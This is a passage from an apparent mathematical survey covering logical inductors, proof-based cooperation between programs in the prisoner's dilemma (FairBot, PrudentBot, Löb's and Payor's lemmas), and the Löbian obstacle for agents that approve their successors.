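| 1/3 | 7/9 | 14/27 | −7/27 |
| 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | −2/27 |

It stops at 2/3. On day 10 the limit is 1/1,024, and the first price that passes is 29/41, or about 0.7073.

Brouwer's theorem is used only to show that the search ends, and the approximate version is enough for that. Suppose the map changes no price by more than δ, and the order never buys or sells more than M shares of any sentence, where M ≥ 1. If the trader buys T_i(p) shares of sentence i, it gains at most 1 − p_i per share. The map raises p_i by the smaller of 1 − p_i and T_i(p). The smaller is at most δ and the larger is at most M, so their product, which bounds the gain on sentence i, is at most δM. The same bound holds for sales. With k sentences and δ = 2^−n/(kM), the total gain is at most 2^−n.

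Since an order is an explicit formula, a program can compute M and a modulus of uniform continuity from it, and so work out in advance a finite grid of prices that must contain a suitable list. RCA0 proves that the search always succeeds, and by conservation so does primitive recursive arithmetic. This search can stop at an approximation, unlike the search for an exact Nash equilibrium, because the gains the market maker allows total at most $1.

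The market maker must keep every trader from exploiting the market, so the algorithm combines their orders into one. But in a simple sum, one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. The second part, the *budgeter*, therefore limits each trader's losses to b dollars. If an order could lose $8 in a world where the trader has only $2 of its budget left, the budgeter scales the whole order down to a quarter of its size. A trader stops trading once its original orders would have lost b dollars in some plausible world. The budgeter leaves a trader's orders unchanged if its losses always stay below b dollars.

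The third part, the *trading firm*, lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the polynomial allows and places no order if the program produces nothing valid in that time. Every efficient trader appears on this list. From day k on, the firm includes trader k once for every whole-dollar budget b, with its orders multiplied by 2^−(k+b). On any given day, sufficiently large budgets don't limit the trader's orders, so the firm can calculate the infinite sum of orders exactly.

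The firm can lose at most $2 in total, which is the sum of b · 2^−(k+b) over all k and b. If trader k exploited the agent, some budget b would leave its orders unchanged. The firm would then receive a fixed share of the trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the other traders, so it would exploit the agent too. But the market maker sets prices for the firm's order each day so that the firm gains at most $1 in total. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the agent.

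### Learning faster than proof

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains in general why such prices are sensible. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect a pattern that a program can find in polynomial time, some trader could use the pattern to exploit the agent.

If the price of φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader who never holds more than one share could buy below 0.4 and sell above 0.6, making at least 20 cents each time. So the price of every sentence converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). Similar trades show that P_∞ is coherent.

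The inductor can also learn patterns long before the proofs are found. If a program can write down φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time and every φ_n is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n) converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each input, because a proof can trace the program's full run. For large n, the inductor assigns probability close to 1 by day n to the claim that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if the run would take far longer than n days.

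When no trader can predict a pattern's outcomes, the inductor assigns probabilities that approach their frequencies. For example, if a sequence of digits of π is so far out that no efficient method predicts them better than chance, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the n-th of these digits being a 7 converges to 1/10.

### Self-knowledge and self-trust

PA can describe the algorithm, so sentences can refer to the inductor's own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the reflection condition for probabilities that change over time. Let φ_n be sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. Let a_n and b_n be probabilities computed from the prices in the way traders compute their orders, and let δ_n be efficiently computable positive rationals that converge to 0. Then there are positive numbers ε_n that converge to 0 such that, for every n:

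- If a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) is at most a_n − δ_n or at least b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

The theorem doesn't bound ε_n for any particular n. ε_n may be greater than 1 for any finite number of days, and on those days the two statements are trivially true.

Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) < 0.8. Then P_n(χ_n) converges to 0.8. Anyone who computes the price on day n can check whether χ_n is true, but no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side of 0.8 the price will fall on. The fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

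The self-trust theorems compare the inductor's beliefs on day n with its beliefs on a later day f(n), where f(n) is computable in time polynomial in f(n). For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expected value on day n, written E_n(X), is the average of P_n("X > i/n") over i = 0, …, n − 1. The difference between P_n(φ_n) and E_n(P_{f(n)}(φ_n)) converges to 0, so the inductor cannot keep expecting its probabilities to change in a particular direction.

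A stronger theorem concerns what the inductor would believe if it learned its later opinion. Let p_n be probabilities computed from the prices, like a_n and b_n above. Let I_n be 0 if P_{f(n)}(φ_n) is at most p_n and 1 if it is more than p_n + δ_n, with a linear rise in between. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. Then

lim inf [E_n(1(φ_n) · I_n) − p_n · E_n(I_n)] ≥ 0 as n → ∞.

If E_n(I_n) stays bounded away from 0, we can divide by it. The inductor's current probability for φ_n, conditional on its later assigning φ_n a probability above p_n, is then at least about p_n. If E_n(I_n) converges to 0, the inequality holds trivially, so the theorem guarantees nothing about later opinions that the inductor considers less and less likely.

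I_n must rise gradually. Suppose φ_n is true if and only if P_{f(n)}(φ_n) < 0.5. Given that the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ_n is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self. But a probability of about 0.5 for φ_n is reasonable if the inductor is given only that the later probability is very close to 0.5. This kind of trust, in one's own probabilities, is easier to obtain than trust in a proof system.

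### The strength of the limit

P_∞ is not computable, even though a program can compute P_n for every n. For an inductor over PA, this already follows from the coherence of P_∞, since computing a coherent distribution over PA requires PA degree. P_∞ is harder to compute than coherence alone requires, because it assigns probability 1 only to theorems and probability 0 only to their negations.

To see why, suppose PA does not refute φ but the price of φ converges to 0. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, yet the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and on every day they are worth $1 each in some plausible world. This trader exploits the agent, so P_∞(φ) must be above 0. Similarly, P_∞(φ) is below 1 unless PA proves φ.

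Given approximations to P_∞, we can therefore decide whether φ is a theorem. We search simultaneously for a proof of φ and for an approximation showing that P_∞(φ) is below 1, and one of these searches must succeed. We can compute the halting set by applying this method to the sentences "program n stops". Conversely, we can compute P_∞ from the halting set, because we can use it to tell when a computable sequence of prices has settled to within a given distance of its limit.

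The limiting beliefs P_∞ are exactly as hard to compute as the halting set, whereas a coherent and reflective probability assignment can have low Turing degree. P_∞ is harder to compute because it gives every undecided sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. ACA0 proves that P_∞ exists as a set, but WKL0 does not.

The same method shows that no logical inductor over PA has a computable bound on convergence that covers every sentence. Suppose a program could compute, for every φ and ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof of φ and for some ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so only the other search succeeds. But no program can decide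 which sentences are theorems of PA.

The inductor also never becomes certain of some true generalizations. Its probability that PA is consistent converges to a number below 1, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, its probability on day n that no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction converges to 1.

### Cost and finite-time guarantees

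Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time. They call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, and elsewhere call it "abysmal". If the firm's order covers 100 sentences, testing one list of prices can involve 2^100 combinations of truth values, or about 10^30. With only ten possible prices per sentence, there are 10^100 possible lists.

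Besides slow convergence, another objection is that the criterion guarantees nothing on any particular day. If we take a logical inductor and set all its prices on day 23 to 0, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true if we change the prices on any finite number of days, which could include every day on which someone needs an answer.

The algorithm itself gives a very weak guarantee at finite times. The firm never gains more than $1, and it never loses more than $2 on its other traders, so the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 15th trader with a budget of $5, the limit is about $3 million. If this trader makes 20 cents each time a price swings from below 0.4 to above 0.6, the bound allows almost 16 million swings.

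Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is impractical. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, whose basic idea appears in practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. They suggest trying a limited subject with a small set of fast traders, using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. The comparison is a reason to study the criterion, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantees.

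"Logical Induction" also concedes that its algorithm has no way to select which questions to work on, so a user cannot direct it to focus on Goldbach's conjecture, for example.

Limiting traders to polynomial time matters less than it seems, because allowing stronger traders amounts to renumbering the days. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, the prices of a polynomial-time inductor on a sparse sequence of days form an inductor for exponential-time traders. For example, if we look only at days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, traders on the n-th of these days have time polynomial in 2^n, which is exponential in n.

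### Later work

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) compares logical induction with a later design for making decisions, the boundedly rational inductive agent. This agent gives each decision problem in a series to the trader that bids the most for it. The paper treats the main results about both designs as exact versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that traders cannot consistently beat the market.

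*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies bounded Dutch books to the training of language models. It limits the class of bettors, as logical induction does, but uses an adversary that learns to find profitable bets. This method is closer to the practical experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed than to their algorithm, which goes through every efficient trader.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical inductors in games between programs that read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only if it can prove something about its opponent either finds the proof within its time limit or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

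## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma only once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

The situation changes if the players submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a pair of programs as a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get more by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that, more generally, any equilibrium in which the players take definite actions becomes a program equilibrium if they submit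 programs that ignore their input and take those actions. But some program equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection. CliqueBot, which J. V. Howard described in the 1980s, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Against CliqueBot, a copy of it gets 2 and any other program gets at most 1, so two copies form a program equilibrium.

Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by a single comment. Simulating the opponent and copying its action would be less fragile, but two programs that do this simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that prove things about each other.

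### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens if the proofs have a length limit. All of them either guessed wrong at first, expecting each program to wait for the other until its search ran out, or gave an invalid argument.

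A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gives the answer. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The proof uses three facts about PA:

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- Distributivity: PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. We now reason inside PA and assume □ψ. The equivalence and the first two facts give □(□ψ → φ), and therefore □□ψ → □φ. Internal necessitation gives □□ψ, so □φ holds, and φ follows by □φ → φ. PA thus proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. By necessitation it also proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

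By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. This is an obstacle for agents that must trust their successors. When φ is the sentence 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since it implies that if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" yields proofs of both parts, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with this result. No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it lacks a proof of cooperation, not when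 it has a proof of defection.

The two FairBots can have different code and even use different theories. One could search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, because both theories contain PA and the argument needs only PA. But the second program is easy to exploit. It gets 0 by cooperating with an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. An agent that relies on its proofs to avoid exploitation needs a theory whose relevant theorems are true.

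Proving mutual cooperation takes very little strength. Once we have written down the PA proof of "A and B", we can check it line by line in RCA0. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, takes more. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. FairBot's defection is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. ACA0 cannot prove it either, because it has the same theorems about numbers as PA.

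### Settling a match in finitely many steps

With no limit on proof length, FairBot isn't an ordinary program, because its search never ends if there is no proof. In general, it would need the halting set to know when to stop searching. The outcomes of matches between FairBot and similar agents are easier to determine. Barasz and colleagues define *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what PA proves about the opponent's actions against them and against simpler modal agents. The formula for such an agent combines these statements using □, "and", "or" and "not".

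*Provability logic* describes how □ behaves. It adds necessitation, distributivity and Löb's theorem, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ, to ordinary propositional logic. When two modal agents meet, their definitions give equations in which each action depends on whether others are provable. A fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution, and another shows that all solutions are provably equivalent.

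We find the solution by filling in a table with levels 0, 1, 2, and so on. At level n, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every level below n. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement of the form □φ is true there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent. Once □φ becomes false, it stays false at every higher level. A match involves only finitely many such statements, so the table can change only finitely often. If two successive levels agree on all of them, no later level differs, so the calculation can stop. If PA proves only true statements, the agents' final actions in the table are the ones they actually take. PA proves a statement about the match exactly when that statement is true at every level.

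Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, and therefore at level 1 and every later level. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects at every later level. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program.

### PrudentBot and the consistency of PA

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. It cooperates only if two conditions hold:

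- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, where PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

The second condition needs PA+1 because FairBot's defection against DefectBot is equivalent to the consistency of PA. In the table, "PA+1 proves φ" counts as true at level n if φ is true at every level from 1 to n − 1. Each entry is the first-named program's action, C for cooperation or D for defection.

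| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
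| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at every level, so PrudentBot's second condition fails from level 2 on, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from there. The condition is true at levels 0 and 1 because there are no levels from 1 to n − 1 to check. FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so it meets the second condition at every level. Only the first condition remains, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so it cooperates with a copy of itself.

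If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, the second condition would also depend on level 0, where both FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot. That condition would then fail from level 1 on, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against a copy of itself.

One extra axiom isn't enough for every opponent. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* considers a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, this program cooperates at levels 0 and 1. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against the program. A PrudentBot that used PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that using a stronger theory for the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. But they also describe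 a series of ever slower FairBots, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot achieves mutual cooperation with at most finitely many of them.

PrudentBot needs some test like its condition about DefectBot to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent acts against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. Since PA proves the same of CooperateBot, the agent cannot tell the two apart and cooperates with both.

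No program does best against every opponent, because one can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. This is still true if the game is restricted to modal agents, because if two modal agents ever act differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

In some games, modal agents have no equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies between players who each submit a modal agent, possibly chosen at random. Whatever probabilities one player chooses with, the other has a reply that wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1. By contrast, reflective oracles, which can answer at random, always allow an equilibrium.

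### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation with fewer rules. *Payor's lemma* states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives a reading in which x means "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if everyone cooperates whenever there is a proof that everyone will (□x → x). The lemma's assumption is that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.

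PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses no self-referential sentence like ψ, no internal necessitation and no form of Löb's theorem. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, it therefore works in every *normal modal logic*, meaning any modal logic in which □ obeys at least necessitation and distributivity.

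*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups whose members may use different extensions of PA. Here □x means that every member's theory proves x. Each member cooperates if their own theory proves □x → x. So if all the theories prove □x → x, everyone cooperates, which is the lemma's assumption. By the post's estimate, this proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with 18 for one that first derives Löb's theorem.

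In a two-player version, each program cooperates exactly if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A and B again stand for cooperation by the first and second programs, so A is equivalent to □(□A → B) and B to □(□B → A). Suppose PA proves A. Then it proves □B → A, so the second program cooperates. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □A → B. By necessitation, it proves □(□A → B), and therefore A. PA proves B by the same argument with the programs exchanged.

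*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains this proof in terms of betrayal. A program betrays its opponent if it defects even though PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Under Payor's condition, a program cooperates if PA proves that its opponent won't betray it. A program that follows this rule never betrays anyone, so two such programs cooperate with each other.

However, in provability logic this program acts exactly like FairBot, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Internal necessitation is enough to show that a program with Payor's condition cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, but showing that FairBot satisfies Payor's condition requires Löb's theorem. Payor's definition does make mutual cooperation easier to prove.

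The saving matters more if □ means something other than provability. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, □x means that x has a probability above some fixed p. Distributivity then fails. For example, if p = 0.9, x and x → y can both have probability 0.91 while y has only 0.82. But the lemma can replace distributivity with a weaker rule, that if x → y is provable, so is □x → □y. It also needs necessitation, which holds if a proof of x lets one infer that x has probability 1, as in the theories that Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb study.

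Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities because, as *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains, one can be confident that one's opinion about x is accurate and still consider x very unlikely. The post looks for a general way to make decisions using the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma but doesn't settle on one.

### Proofs of limited length

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a given length. Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. The proof system must allow abbreviations and have a notation that takes about log k characters to write a number k. It must also be able to verify its own proofs within a limited length, which we call E(k). If φ has a proof of at most k characters, then □_k φ has a proof of at most E(k) characters.

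Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and f a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose the system proves that, for all k,

□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number K such that the system proves p(k) for all k > K. Critch expects E to be roughly linear in real theorem provers, so f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while tracking proof lengths. It uses a statement ψ(k) equivalent to □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), where g(k) grows faster than log k and E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then another proof of at most E(g(k)) characters shows that such a proof exists. Together they give a proof of p(k) of at most g(k) + E(g(k)) characters, apart from terms that grow more slowly than f(k). For large k this is less than f(k), so p(k) holds by assumption. Thus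 □_{g(k)} ψ(k) implies p(k), and this single argument proves ψ(k) for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so ψ(k) has a proof shorter than g(k), and p(k) follows.

Let FairBot_k search all proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its own copy. By the definition of FairBot_k, the theorem's assumption holds with f(k) = k. So if E is linear, two copies cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

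Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits, if each allows extra proof length for a longer opponent. When E is linear, slightly more than 6ℓ² extra characters are enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that is about six million extra characters.

The limit also removes the need for a consistency axiom in the match against DefectBot. PA can prove that FairBot_k defects by checking every proof of up to k characters, though the written-out check may be impossibly long. The search is finite but impractical, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of 100 characters. Critch doesn't calculate how large k has to be. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* sketches a bounded version of Payor's lemma but doesn't give exact lengths.

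### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and used randomness to prevent the infinite regress. With a small probability ε, *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so with probability 1 the chain ends. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies it. Let N be the expected number of nested calls. Another call happens with probability 1 − ε, and the expected number after it is again N, so N = (1 − ε)(1 + N), or

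N = (1 − ε) / ε.

For ε = 0.05 this is 19, and the chance of more than 100 nested calls is about 0.6%. The argument needs only elementary probability, with no theorem about provability.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is not too large. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Cooperating costs a player 1, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2, so the opponent's expected payoff is

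1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

For ε < 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff is highest at q = 1, so the opponent should always cooperate. At ε = 0.1, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.2. If a lone defector got 11 instead of 3, ε could be at most 1/10, because always defecting would yield 11ε + (1 − ε), which exceeds 2 for any larger ε.

Unlike FairBot, the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it is slightly exploitable. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a weakness. The program also always cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in an AXRP interview about program equilibrium, *49* (2026).

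Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with a nested call in place of the previous round. The same method can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs, with 1 − ε as the discount factor.

With three players, the method can fail to stop. Suppose each run stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both other players. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is more than one if ε < 1/2. The probability s that the whole process ends satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s², and for ε < 1/2 the relevant solution is s = ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, the process ends with probability 1/9.

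Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024, presented in 2025) by giving all programs a shared source of random numbers. Runs at the same depth can then stop together, so the process ends with probability 1 for any number of players. They proved a *folk theorem* for such programs, which shows that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium as long as every player gets more than the others could force them down to. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs still reach more equilibria than Oesterheld's original programs, but not all those that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing source code.

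### Assumptions and weak points

The table compares what each program needs in order to cooperate with its own copy and what can go wrong.

| Program | Basis for cooperation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Identical source code | Any change to the code |
| FairBot | Löb's theorem for PA | Unlimited search; cooperates with CooperateBot |
| PrudentBot | Löb's theorem, and PA+1 for one condition | Opponents whose defection against DefectBot needs a stronger theory |
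| Program with Payor's condition | Necessitation and distributivity | Same behavior as FairBot if □ means provability |
| FairBot_k | Bounded version of Löb's theorem | Limit too short, or search too long |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Running the opponent, with a chance of stopping | Long running times; more than two players |

Proof-based programs need opponents they can reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. A simulator needs only an exact copy of the network and enough time to run it. Experiments with language models that read each other's code, such as those in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), don't require formal proofs either.

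Both approaches assume that players exchange their source code reliably. Barasz and colleagues consider this the most artificial part of the setup and don't conclude that rational agents in general would cooperate.

Programs that use different methods can also cooperate. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) that ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, and a proof-based FairBot cooperate in equilibrium. The simulator either cooperates at once or copies its opponent's move, so it cooperates if the proof-based program does. The proof-based program cooperates if PA proves that the simulator cooperates. So if PA proves that the simulator cooperates, then the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, and both programs cooperate.

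## Agents that must trust their successors

A program like FairBot needs a proof about only one move by one opponent, but an agent that builds its own successor must prove much more, because the successor may take many actions that the agent cannot foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only on proofs, so what matters is the strength of the theory they reason in.

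### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, and call this goal G. The current version, M₁, takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that G will hold if it does. It considers replacing itself with M₂, a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Let b → G be the statement that G holds if M₂ takes action b, and let □ now mean "T proves". M₁ could try to reason as follows:

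1. If M₂ takes action b, then □(b → G), because M₂ acts only on such proofs.
2. □(b → G) → (b → G), because what T proves is true.
3. So if M₂ takes action b, G holds.

M₁ can establish line 1 by reading M₂'s code. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if it already proves b → G. M₁ would therefore have to find a proof of b → G for every action M₂ might ever take, which would leave little need for M₂. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. M₁ cannot rule out that T is inconsistent, and an inconsistent T would prove b → G for every action, including overwriting the file.

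M₁ can approve M₂ if M₁ reasons in a stronger theory than M₂ does. Let T₀ be PA, and let T_{k+1} be T_k plus the *reflection principle* for T_k, the statements "if T_k proves φ, then φ" for all sentences φ. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. Each version reasons in a weaker theory than the last, and the process ends after ten replacements because an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀.

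A taller tower allows more replacements, but they still run out eventually. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied towers that continue through the infinite ordinals, where level ω comes after all the finite levels. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, such as a million, but then at most a million more replacements can follow. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the replacements run out wherever the agent starts.

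### Endless chains of theories

To avoid running out of theories, we need an infinite chain in which T₀ proves that T₁ is trustworthy, T₁ proves that T₂ is, and so on. The most direct attempt defines each T_n as PA plus the reflection principle for T_{n+1}. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though the definition looks circular.

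All these theories are inconsistent. Let U be PA plus the statement "some T_n is consistent". In U, we can take a consistent T_n. It contains PA and proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, so it proves everything that U proves. Since T_n is consistent, U is too. U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. This means PA proves that every T_n is inconsistent. Each T_n contains PA, so it proves that T_{n+1} is both consistent and inconsistent.

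The argument works only if PA can prove that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids this by adding a condition. T_n is PA plus the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_{n+1} is consistent,

where ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. For any particular n, PA can check that n codes no such proof, so T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent. PA cannot show this for all n at once, because it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

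T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. To show this, we first reason in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the first number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. Then T_n has the same theorems as PA, T_{n−1} amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA, and T₀ adds only finitely many layers of this kind. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, so all the added axioms are true.

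The proof doesn't need ZFC. Fallenstein notes that the condition can refer to contradictions in T₀ itself. The proof then requires only the belief that PA remains consistent after adding any finite number of layers of consistency statements. The theories still get weaker along the chain, but they all contain PA. Their proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, eventually stops falling.

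Consistency is enough for a goal like never overwriting the file. Suppose T_{n+1} falsely proved that the file would never be overwritten if M₂ took action b. Then M₂ would overwrite the file at some time after taking b. Simulating the system up to that time would give a proof of this in T_{n+1}, so T_{n+1} would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T_n, so an agent that reasons in T_n can trust T_{n+1} about such goals.

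Other goals require more. A theory is *1-consistent* if it stays consistent when we add any true statement of the form "for every x, …", where the rest is a finite check. It is *2-consistent* if the same holds for true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) summarizes what is known about chains that a program can list. The table applies this summary to three goals.

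| Goal | What the successor's theory must be | Is there an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| The file is never overwritten | Consistent | Yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | 1-consistent | Yes |
| Every file eventually stops changing | 2-consistent | No |

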